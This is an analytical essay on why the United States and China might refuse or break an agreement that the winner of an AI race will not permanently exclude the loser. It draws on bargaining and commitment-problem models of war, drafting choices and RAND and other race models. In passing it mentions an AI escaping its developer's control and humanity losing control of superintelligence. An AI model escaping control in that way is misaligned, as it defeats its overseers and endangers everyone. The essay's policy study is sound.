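# Why Actors Racing for Decisive AI Advantage May Refuse Mutual Non-Exclusion Agreements

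## What a non-exclusion agreement would promise

In a non-exclusion agreement, rivals promise that whichever of them gains a decisive lead in artificial intelligence will not use it to shut the others out of power permanently. No such treaty exists. The idea is part of a wider debate about competition between the United States and China. Some researchers and officials in that debate expect that whichever country first builds AI far more capable than people will permanently dominate the other.

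In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that the two countries could in principle agree, before either knows which will reach superintelligence first, that the winner will respect the other's national sovereignty and share the benefits. They reason that a state would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of holding everything. The two options have the same average, but the guarantee removes the risk of ending with nothing. However, the promise falls due only once one side has superintelligence, and by then that side no longer faces the risk that gave it a reason to share.

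### The basic terms

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses *powerful AI* to mean systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Other writers call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and usually reserve *superintelligence* for systems well beyond it.

A *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA) is the lead that such a system might give its owner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Patell and Guest use a stricter definition from forthcoming work by Coates: the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power, and can sustain that position indefinitely. How long the advantage lasts affects how long a promise must hold. A state that could overrun its rivals today but expects them to catch up in five years meets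 Bostrom's definition but not the stricter one, and its rivals would need its promise to hold for only those five years.

Many large leads meet neither definition. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the example of a country that could win a war, but only with sizable losses. The United States was more powerful by all measures than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but Mateusz judges that it failed in all three. Analysts dispute whether AI could confer a DSA. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt in *Against racing to AGI* that it would if the runner-up were only slightly behind.

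*Exclusion* means using a DSA to permanently deny a rival its sovereignty or any chance to regain power. Falling behind in a market does not count. Patell and Guest's narrower term, *trampling*, means using a DSA to undermine a country's survival. A country could be excluded without being trampled, for instance if the winner left its government in place but forbade it from ever building advanced AI.

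MacAskill and Moorhouse's bargain has a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. A rival who foresees the breach may launch a *preventive attack* to stop the other side from becoming stronger. (A preemptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent.) An agreement is *self-enforcing* when each side keeps it because it gains more by keeping it than by breaking it, without an outside authority to enforce it.

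A company that breaks a contract can be taken to court, and the police can enforce the ruling, but states have no comparable authority above them. The International Court of Justice can rule only on states that accept its jurisdiction, and enforcement of its judgments goes through the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The research group Forethought, in a working note proposing an international convention on AI, acknowledges that the League of Nations and the UN have been "pretty toothless". It also points to narrower treaties that did better, such as the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, though neither had to survive one member growing stronger than all the others. States usually keep their word because they expect to deal with each other again. As Patell and Guest observe, this depends on the others having later opportunities to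 impose consequences, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) may have removed those opportunities.

### How it differs from other AI agreements

The published proposal most similar to a non-exclusion agreement is a policy Patell and Guest call restraint, under which the United States would choose not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if its AI made that easy. Restraint applies only to the United States, whereas every signatory to a non-exclusion agreement would promise the same thing before anyone knew which of them would win the race and have to keep the promise. Both leave states free to race and limit only what the winner does afterwards, while most proposals for AI agreements limit the race but not what the winner does.

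A halt stops the race itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commits each party not to develop, deploy or seek to develop superintelligence by any means. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a formal model in which a mutual moratorium is not necessarily against a state's self-interest, contrary to critics who say each state would do better by defecting. But even if both sides accept a halt, the leader can still use the AI, army and economy it already has, and if it breaks the ban on development, the ban doesn't limit what it does next. A delay also leaves open what the first to build superintelligence may do. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence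 from 2030 to 2040, but they would still face that question in 2040.

A cap permits development up to a limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the same draft treaty sets its training thresholds in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. The leader may build anything below such a threshold and use it freely, including against its rivals. The cap also becomes less restrictive over time, since Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect better algorithms eventually to bring superintelligence within reach of widely accessible hardware.

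Sharing benefits is also different from non-exclusion. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a self-enforcing pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Under such a pact, the laggard might receive new drugs and better power plants while the leader kept the one technology it could use to overrun the laggard.

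Some offers combine benefits with a promise about sovereignty. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes one from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He proposes that once it is clear the United States will win, it should guarantee noninterference in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China should accept a nonproliferation regime. This offer includes a non-exclusion promise, but it would come late. China would already know it had lost and would have little to bargain with except the threat of sabotage, which Aschenbrenner gives as one reason for making the offer.

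A laggard gives up that threat when it pledges not to attack a rival's AI projects. Forethought's convention has a similar requirement. Apart from the United States, only countries that verifiably pause frontier development and refrain from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) may send delegates. Taken alone, such a pledge lets the leader finish its system undisturbed and then use it against the states that made the pledge. It is therefore natural for a laggard to trade this pledge for the leader's promise not to exclude it.

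### What the drafters would have to settle

Invasion and the forced removal of a government are easy to list as acts of exclusion, but it is harder to classify acts that leave the losing state in place. Amadori and colleagues describe a winner that uses its DSA to stop every other AI program, by threat or by force, and so makes its dominance permanent. Aschenbrenner's nonproliferation regime could reach much the same result by treaty, leaving China sovereign but permanently without superintelligence. A drafter who takes "any chance to regain power" seriously has to count a permanent ban as exclusion, and would need to give the ban an expiry date or set conditions under which the loser could acquire the technology. The winner will object that more owners of superintelligence mean more ways for it to go wrong. This objection is fair, and the agreement has to resolve it.

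It is harder to decide whether a non-exclusion agreement should cover economic dominance. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary first-mover gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. Temporary gains are part of ordinary competition. For self-reinforcing advantages, the workable rule is probably to forbid deliberate acts of exclusion, such as a permanent embargo on computer chips, but to allow one economy to grow faster than another.

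The next choice is who makes the promise. In the United States, companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI, so a text that binds only the government's own projects would not cover them. Patell and Guest think this problem is smaller than it looks, because governments buy from companies and rivals tend to assume the two are connected anyway. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. MIRI's draft covers companies by forbidding signatories to let anyone in their jurisdiction work toward superintelligence, and a non-exclusion agreement could similarly make states answerable for their companies.

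Successor governments pose a worse problem. A treaty formally binds the state whoever runs it, but officials and their aims change. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home, and the promise would then depend on people who never made it. An exit clause could also undermine the promise. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, and a similar clause here would let the winner withdraw lawfully just when its promise began to matter.

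How long the promise must last depends on what the rivals fear. Patell and Guest note that rivals who expect to catch up need reassurance only until the strategic situation changes. If they fear a DSA in the strict sense, no end date is safe. The drafters also need a starting point. Forethought's note suggests starting when a panel of leading experts, guided by technical benchmarks, declares that rapid AI-driven progress has begun. The note places that threshold early enough that no country is yet far more powerful than the others, and that threats such as refusing to supply essential equipment still have force.

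The agreement would also have to specify what the loser keeps. At a minimum, the loser would keep its borders and government. To be able to recover, it would need more, such as chips, data centers and the right to train its own models. It may also need nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence is a key check on the power of technologically advanced states to impose their political preferences on weaker ones. The winner would have to respect a working deterrent with or without a treaty, so a loser that traded its deterrent for assurances would have only those assurances to rely on.

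All of these choices can end up in language that binds nobody. Patell and Guest mention a public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that do not undermine others' sovereignty. As a treaty clause it might read:

> Each Party shall use powerful AI only in ways that respect the sovereignty of the other Party.

Two governments could sign this and argue for decades over whether an influence campaign or a chip embargo violates it. A testable clause names acts, quantities and a means of checking (the figures are only illustrative):

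> For thirty years, each Party shall keep at least 98 percent of its advanced AI chips at registered sites, shall admit the other Party's inspectors to any such site within 48 hours of a request, and shall not seize, disable or cut off supplies to the other Party's sites.

The inspections are modeled on the plan in *AI 2040*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, both countries move their chips to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors may inspect, and the United States can then be confident about at least 98.5% of China's chips. A refused visit or a disabled data center is a breach that both sides can recognize. However, the clause protects only the loser's computing power and doesn't cover anything else the winner might do to the loser.

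Drafters also have to decide whether to put such numbers in the treaty. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* includes best guesses to make the text concrete, but says a real treaty might leave them out, as the NPT left the details of inspection to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Postponing the details of a non-exclusion agreement is dangerous because the parties may end up negotiating them when one side is already far ahead, and that side will write them.

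### States that expect a decisive advantage and states that do not

The value of the promise depends on what a government thinks AI will do. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine is that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. The extinction doctrine is that humanity will lose control of such a system, and the replacement doctrine is that AI will take over much human work without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order.

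A government that holds the replacement view can sign easily, because it gives up nothing it expects to have, but it will resist intrusive inspections against a danger it does not believe in. One that fears extinction will prefer a halt, since it expects no state to win. Only governments that expect a DSA take the promise as written, and they include those with the most to gain from refusing it. Patell and Guest argue that even the perceived threat of a DSA could be enough to tempt adversaries into preventive conflict.

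Washington and Beijing may disagree about whether the winner of an AI race takes everything. Rendall and colleagues cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They find no comparable bid for superintelligence in China's public words or behavior. Mateusz, writing in early 2025, judged that the Chinese Communist Party was mostly interested in specific applications of AI. But the evidence is mixed for both countries. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which seems inconsistent with a belief that the winner takes everything. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

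A non-exclusion agreement can fail at three points. A government confident of winning may refuse to sign because it would have to give up some of the advantage it expects to gain. Two governments may sign while the outcome is uncertain, and the winner may then break the agreement once nobody is left to punish it. Or the side that is falling behind may expect the other to break the agreement after winning, and so attack first while it still can.

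## Whether each side would sign: an agreed share against the gamble of racing

A government might refuse a non-exclusion agreement even if it were certain that everyone would keep it. If we assume for now that everyone would, each side only has to compare an agreed share of what advanced AI brings with the gamble of racing for all of it.

### The signing calculation

Let exclusion be worth 10 to the winner and 0 to the loser, let an equal share be worth 5, and let racing cost each side 1, win or lose. If q is a government's own estimate of its chance of winning, it expects 10q − 1 from racing. It signs if

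> 5 ≥ 10q − 1

or in other words if q is no higher than 0.6. These are invented values. They show which way each consideration pushes, and say nothing about how close any real government is to signing.

Two governments that know they are evenly matched both put q at 0.5. Racing is then worth 4 to each, and both sign. If each instead puts its own chance at 0.65, racing looks worth 5.5 to both, and both refuse. Their estimates add up to 1.3, so at least one of them is wrong, but each can believe the other is. An unequal split would not help, because each side demands at least 5.5 and there is only 10 to divide. With these costs, a split can satisfy both sides only if their estimates add up to 1.2 or less.

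A risk of catastrophe can lead both governments to sign, even if each remains just as confident of beating the other. If there is a 10% chance that the race leaves both sides with nothing, the expected winnings at q = 0.65 fall from 6.5 to 5.85, and racing is worth 4.85 after its cost, so both sign. An 8% chance would also be enough for both to sign.

If both sides agree that one of them is ahead and that its q is 0.8, racing is worth 7 to the leader and 1 to the laggard. The leader would refuse an equal split, but both sides would accept any split that gives the leader 7 to 9 and the laggard the remaining 1 to 3. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) gives the general form of this range. If a state would win a war with probability p, both sides prefer any settlement that gives that state between p minus its own costs and p plus its opponent's costs.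 A drafter who insisted on an equal split would therefore rule out deals that both sides prefer to racing. The laggard's smaller share might be its borders, its government and a limited number of chips.

The decision also depends on how bad losing is. If the loser's payoff is −10, for instance because exclusion means conquest, racing at q = 0.65 is worth only 6.5 − 3.5 − 1 = 2. Both sides then sign, and a government would refuse an equal share only if it put its chance of winning above 0.8.

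All of this assumes that signing ends the race, but a non-exclusion agreement alone does not do that. If both sides keep racing, the race still lowers each side's payoff by 1 and carries a 10% risk of ruin, whether they sign or not. An equal share is then worth 3.5, against 4.85 for racing without an agreement at q = 0.65, so both refuse again. Fear of catastrophe is therefore a reason to sign only if the agreement also limits the race.

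### Why both sides may expect to win

Political scientists call the case of the two 0.65s *mutual optimism*. Slantchev and Tarar take the idea from Geoffrey Blainey, who held that diplomatic crises tend to become wars when the two sides disagree about their relative strength. Each side demands at least what it expects to get by fighting, so if both expect to win with few losses, there may be no settlement that satisfies both.

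Rational governments could in principle compare their evidence and correct their estimates. According to James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), one reason they often don't is that states have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. In the calculation above, a laggard that persuades the leader that its chance is 0.4 rather than 0.2 can hold out for 3 instead of 1. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that applies Fearon's argument to AI, mentions a Soviet parade at which the same fighter planes reportedly flew over, looped around beyond the horizon and flew over again.

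Such errors are easier to make about AI than about aircraft. The essay points out that satellites can show roughly how much data center capacity a rival has, but not which algorithms run there or what the resulting systems can do. Outsiders know even less once developers keep their best models internal, though a well-placed spy would help. Rendall and colleagues add that measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong even when nobody is hiding anything. They also note that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

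Overconfidence may also bias each side's decision. In the models of *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009), overconfident strategies are the only equilibrium once the benefit of a contested prize is large enough relative to what is lost by contesting it. Permanent dominance would be such a prize. But these models describe how a trait evolves and don't measure how far a modern government, with intelligence agencies and rival advisers, shares the bias.

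Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, dispute the whole explanation. They prove that mutual optimism never leads rational states to war when everyone knows that war is wasteful, war happens only if both sides prefer it to a negotiated settlement, and both can see that it is coming. Roughly, a rival's readiness to fight is evidence of its strength, and a rational state would take that evidence into account.

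Slantchev and Tarar reply that these models let either side impose peace on an opponent that strictly prefers war. In their own model neither side can do this, and optimism leads to war through a bargaining gamble. With the values used above, suppose a leader does not know whether its rival's chance of winning is 50% (strong) or 20% (weak). The least the rival would accept is 4 if it is strong and 1 if it is weak. If the leader offers 4, either type accepts and the leader keeps 6. If it offers 1, a weak rival accepts and the leader keeps 9, but a strong rival refuses and the leader gets a race worth 4. The low offer gives the leader more on average whenever it thinks the rival is less than 60% likely to be strong. A rational leader will then make the low offer, and will sometimes end up in a race that an offer of 4 would have prevented.

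The reply seems right for AI, since either government can race without the other's consent and neither can make the other sign. Fey and Ramsay's reasoning is still useful in practice, because a rival's refusal of an equal share is informative. The rival may know something about its own program, or it may be bluffing to get a larger share. A government should at least reconsider its estimate of 0.65 before giving up on an agreement.

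### Signing before the likely winner is known

The bargain suggested in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has to be struck early, because the laggard's share shrinks as a leader emerges. At even odds, both sides accept an equal share. When the leader's chance of winning is 0.8, the laggard can get at most 3. At 0.95, it can get at most 1.5, and it would accept almost any share because racing is now worth −0.5 to it. Both sides would still sign some deal, but that deal would give the laggard less protection.

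MacAskill and Moorhouse see the same pattern within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain such power from AI, those people will do more to keep it, and restrictions will come too late.

However, early uncertainty helps only if both sides recognize it. Two governments that each privately expect to win will refuse an equal share no matter how early the offer comes. Better information could correct their estimates, but it could also reveal a leader, who would then ask for more than half. The best time to sign is when both sides can see that the race is close but can't tell who will win.

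### What the formal models of the race find

Most mathematical models of the race predict what each state would do without a binding agreement. Their results differ on whether fear of a catastrophe would hold a state back, mainly because the models make different assumptions about how much one state's restraint reduces the danger.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, let two countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them builds AGI. The first mover receives A and the other receives B. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances, while one that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival wins with probability x, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands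 for the risk of misuse, loss of control or war. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

> (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the difference in value between coming first and second. If this exceeds c, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is larger, the countries face a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

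Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the left side is 2. With c at 1, each country expects 6 if both keep to the baseline and 5 if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets 7 and leaves its rival with 3, so both are tempted to accelerate. With c at 3, accelerating alone brings only 5, so a country that trusts its rival to keep to the baseline will do the same.

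In a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, both countries prefer 6 to 5, so both would sign a binding pact on pace if they knew it would hold. The difficulty is keeping it. A credible promise to share would also weaken the dilemma by narrowing the gap between A and B. If the winner kept 7 and the loser got 5, the left side would fall to 0.5, and restraint would be stable even with c at 1.

RAND's later study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a harsher scenario, a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes accumulating risks that threaten both countries, such as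 misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Both RAND studies find that cooperation is possible when the shared danger is large enough.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if the usual case for racing is correct, racing is dangerous enough to make an agreement preferable. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own developer if it escaped control. Rivals who understood the stakes would have reason to attack the project. Whoever controlled the system would hold the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, which in the American case could end liberal democracy.

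Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for the coordination game in RAND's model. Each state would prefer restraint if it expected restraint from the other, and would race only if it expected the other to race. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, it builds, because 10% is less than 20%. If verification reduced the Chinese risk to 5%, it would hold back.

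The argument is persuasive when both states race, but less so when one could race alone against a rival that has stopped. That state could take more time over safety and would have less reason to fear defeat. The domestic danger may not deter every government either, because leaders who expect to control the system themselves may welcome the power it gives them.

In the moratorium model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, one state can reduce the danger by pausing even if its rival races. A pause makes the state's own system completely safe, and the state can still win because pausing slows its development without ending it. A state that races develops faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The paper bases this figure on expert surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

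The model measures the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win. In a winner-takes-all race between evenly matched states, with little randomness in who wins, both states race if that harm is below about 1.6. If it is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. The range between these thresholds is a world of trust, where each pauses if it expects the other to. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More randomness in the outcome also lowers them, because extra speed then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

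In this model, if the leader would win nine times in ten at equal pace and catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races to catch up. In the signing calculation, the leader was the one that refused. The results differ because the leader loses only some speed by pausing in this model, while a non-exclusion agreement would require it to give up part of the prize. Even when the model raises the loser's payoff, it takes nothing from the winner, so it understates how much a confident leader would resist sharing.

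Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleakest result by assuming that restraint does not reduce the danger at all. In this model, the race is already under way, and a state that doesn't deploy its AGI first must expect its rival to deploy. Suppose the prize is worth 10, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, deploying reduces a state's payoff by 1, and a catastrophe reduces each side's payoff by 20. Deploying first is worth 5 − 10 − 1 = −6. Letting the rival deploy is worth −10, because the follower gets no prize and faces the same risk of catastrophe. Each state therefore deploys, although both would do better if neither did, since each would then get zero. If a catastrophe instead reduces each side's payoff by 200, deploying first is worth −96 and letting the rival deploy is worth −100, so going first is still better by 4. Tan calls the conditions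 under which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

Tan notes that under nuclear deterrence, a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait. With AGI, greater danger can instead speed up the race. If a government believes that its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, it expects going first to lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. That adds 2 to the value of going first if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20, and 20 if it would mean a loss of 200. Both governments can believe that they are the more careful one, which is another form of mutual optimism.

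Sharing the prize reduces the pressure to go first. In the example where a catastrophe is a loss of 20, promising the follower 40% of the prize would make both options worth −8, and any larger share would remove the reason to go first. With an equal split, no prize is large enough to make preemption worthwhile. Tan also considers making the deployer post collateral, but fully correcting its incentives would require twice the loss from global ruin, which no state could pay.

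Tan attributes the difference from RAND's first study to timing, since Abraham and colleagues model the choice before the race begins, when the rival may still hold back. The same cancellation appears in RAND's numbers. If the rival accelerates, a country gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back, and both figures already include c, so a larger c would not change the choice. Which model fits depends on whether a government thinks its rival can still be stopped or persuaded. RAND's coordination game is more plausible early in the race, while Tan's model is more plausible if a rival is weeks from deployment and nobody can verify a pause.

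Abraham and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman, Tan and the moratorium paper all describe situations in which both states would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so both would sign an agreement to hold back if it were certain to work. But these models assume that both sides agree on who is likely to win. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions as a limitation of their model, and the moratorium paper leaves uncertainty about the size of the lead to future work. Two governments that each put their own chance of winning at 0.65 could accept the models' equations and still refuse an equal share.

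## Whether the winner would keep its promise

The loser would collect its share only after the winner had become strong enough to withhold it. The signing calculation left out this risk by treating the share as safe once both governments had signed. Most of the theory about such bargains comes from research on the causes of war.

### The cheaper bargain

James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* examines why states fight even though war is costly and both sides should therefore prefer some settlements to fighting. Similarly, some splits in the signing calculation were better for both sides than racing. In the article's example, two states can divide $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. War is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31.

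Fearon argues that the lack of a world government, a common explanation for war, explains why states are able to fight but not why they choose war over a deal that would spare both sides its losses. To explain a war, one has to show what keeps the two sides from reaching such a deal or from relying on it.

Private information is one such obstacle, and it can produce the mutual optimism described above. A commitment problem is another, and it can arise even when both governments know the exact odds and fully understand each other's motives. Better intelligence could therefore correct mutual optimism and still leave the two sides without a deal.

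Only one state can hold a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), so two states cannot split it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that even when a prize cannot be divided, there is a bargain that both states would prefer to war. They could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. Both would gain on average, but only if the loser of the draw accepted the result, and a loser that could still fight might not.

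### How a shift in power destroys the bargain

A model adapted from *Rationalist explanations for war* shows when the cheaper bargain fails. The values are invented. A leader and a laggard divide a pie worth 1 in every period, without end. The discount factor is 0.9, which means that a payoff one period later is worth 90% as much today. All the pies together are therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Either side can start a war, and the victor takes every pie from then on. If the laggard would win with probability p and war costs it c, then

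> fighting now is worth 10p − c

With an even chance of winning and a war cost of 2, the laggard gets 5 − 2 = 3 by fighting now.

To keep the peace, the leader can give the laggard the whole of today's pie, which is worth 1. It cannot hand over later pies in advance and can only promise a share of them. Suppose that the leader's AI will make it stronger next period, and that it will then set the terms. It will leave the laggard only what the laggard could still get by fighting. That amount is never below 0, because the laggard can always give in rather than fight a war that would leave it worse off. If p′ is the laggard's chance of winning from next period on, then

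> peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (10p′ − c), or 1 if 10p′ − c is negative

The laggard fights if war now is worth more than this.

| Laggard's chance next period | Cost of war to the laggard | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Fight |
| 0.45 | 2 | 3 | 3.25 | Accept peace |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Accept peace |

In the first row, the laggard's chance of winning a war drops at once from 0.5 to 0.05. A later war would be worth 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 to it, so it would give in and get nothing after today. In the second row, a later war would still be worth 2.5 to the laggard, so the leader has to give it at least that much. In the third row, war is so destructive that the laggard gains nothing by fighting, even with a 0.5 chance of winning.

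The thresholds between these cases are fairly sharp. If war would reduce the laggard's payoff by 2, the laggard fights whenever its chance of winning will fall below about 0.42. If that chance will fall to 0.05, it fights as long as war would reduce its payoff by less than 4.

The war in the first row leaves both sides worse off than a kept agreement would. Suppose the leader gave up today's pie and promised the laggard a quarter of every later one, which is a simple non-exclusion agreement. If the leader kept its word, the deal would be worth 3.25 to the laggard and 6.75 to the leader, while a war gives each side 3, after each loses 2 to the fighting. But once the leader's chance of winning is 0.95, it can demand the promised quarter too, and the laggard will give it up. The laggard can foresee this, so it fights.

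In this model, a period is the time the two sides need to react to each other and strike a new deal, and its length matters as much as the size of the shift. A change that would be gradual over ten years could amount to a single sudden drop over ten weeks, because the laggard would have no chance to renegotiate along the way. How large and fast an AI power shift would be is a separate, empirical question.

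### The peace that the laggard fears

In the first row, neither side expects a second war. After the shift the laggard would rather give in than fight, so the leader has no need to attack. The laggard fights now to avoid the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept later. *Rationalist explanations for war* makes the same point about the Gulf War of 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to bargain from a much stronger position.

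The article also applies the argument to 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary from within. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack. But once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a somewhat more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to accept it. Such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

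A non-exclusion agreement that only forbids the winner from attacking would not cover the more likely form of exclusion, in which the winner tells the loser to shut down its data centers and the loser complies without a fight.

A slower shift in power makes war less likely but doesn't make the promise more reliable. Suppose that the laggard's chance of winning falls by five percentage points each period, from 0.5 to 0.05, and that war would reduce its payoff by 2. The leader can keep the peace by giving it 75% of the first pie, then 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 50% of the next five, and nothing after that. These shares are worth exactly 3 today, as much as fighting, so the laggard never has a reason to fight, even though it ends up with nothing.

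The same is true when war is very destructive. In the third row of the table, the laggard accepts peace on any terms, so the leader need not offer it anything. The absence of war is therefore poor evidence that a non-exclusion agreement is working.

### What a winner could credibly offer

The example so far assumes that the leader sets all the later terms. Powell instead calculates the most it could credibly offer, however the two sides bargain. A state will not keep to a deal that gives it less than it could get by fighting, so it can credibly promise the other side only what remains after it takes that amount. After the drop to 0.05, the winner would get 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 from a war, allowing for its losses of 2. It could therefore credibly leave the loser up to 2.5, or a quarter of every pie. Peace would then be worth up to 3.25 to the laggard today, and war would no longer be certain.

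> War is certain if the laggard's value of fighting now is greater than 1 + 0.9 × (10 − the winner's value of fighting later)

Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side receives what it would get by fighting. In the example, war is certain only if the winner would lose less than about 1.7 from a later war.

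For a state with a DSA, the cost of a later war is probably well below that. If it is only 0.1, the winner would get 9.4 by fighting and could credibly leave the laggard no more than 6% of each pie. Peace would then be worth at most 1.54 to the laggard, against 3 for fighting now. A more decisive advantage makes the winner's promise less credible, because the laggard can rely on keeping only about as much as the winner would lose by fighting for it.

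Even the larger offer of a quarter depends on the loser being ready to fight for it. At odds of 0.05, a war is worth −1.5 to the loser, so if the winner demands the last quarter, the loser does better to surrender it. *Rationalist explanations for war* calls this a second commitment problem. If the declining state could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would not need to attack now. But a government facing almost certain defeat would find it hard to commit to fighting, and the winner would know this.

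The fixed war cost in these examples may understate what a war between nuclear powers would destroy. In another version of Powell's model, war destroys a fraction d of all future benefits. If both states are very patient, war is then certain when the rising state's chance of winning increases by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys 20% of future benefits, that threshold is 25 percentage points. The 45-point increase in the example makes war certain unless the war would destroy at least 31% of them. A full nuclear exchange would surely destroy more than that, but a campaign of sabotage against data centers might not.

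A winner may also have reasons of its own to break the promise. The definition of exclusion includes denying the loser any chance to regain power, so a winner that keeps its promise has to accept that its lead may shrink. This puts the winner in the position of the declining state. Suppose that its chance of winning is 0.95 and the loser is about to return to even odds. If the winner fights now, it gets 7.5. If it waits, it gets today's pie and, provided it still sets the terms, 7 out of the next 10, which comes to 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, slightly less than it gets by fighting. In practice, it could order the loser to stop rebuilding instead of fighting.

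A winner that leaves the loser intact also has to keep guarding against it. Powell shows that a state may prefer trying to eliminate a threat if deterring it forever costs more than fighting. President Eisenhower appears to have considered this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. AI might make guarding cheaper, but it would also make eliminating the threat cheaper.

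Domestic politics can add to the temptation. In another model, Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose war over a settlement that would leave the country better off, if victory makes the faction more likely to stay in power. Leaders who expected to keep office by eliminating a foreign rival could break a non-exclusion agreement for the same reason.

The argument so far assumes that the winner will take whatever it can, but some winners might not want to. If the laggard thinks the winner would share equally forever with probability b, and would otherwise leave the laggard nothing, peace is worth up to 1 + 4.5b to the laggard. This is better than fighting when b is above about 0.44.

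*Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether its interests conflict with those of a rising state. If the declining state contains the rising state in limited ways short of war, a hostile rising state has less reason to fake cooperation. Cooperation then becomes a more credible sign of good intentions, and can dissuade the declining state from preventive war even when the power shift is large. In this model, preventive war is rational only if the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible.

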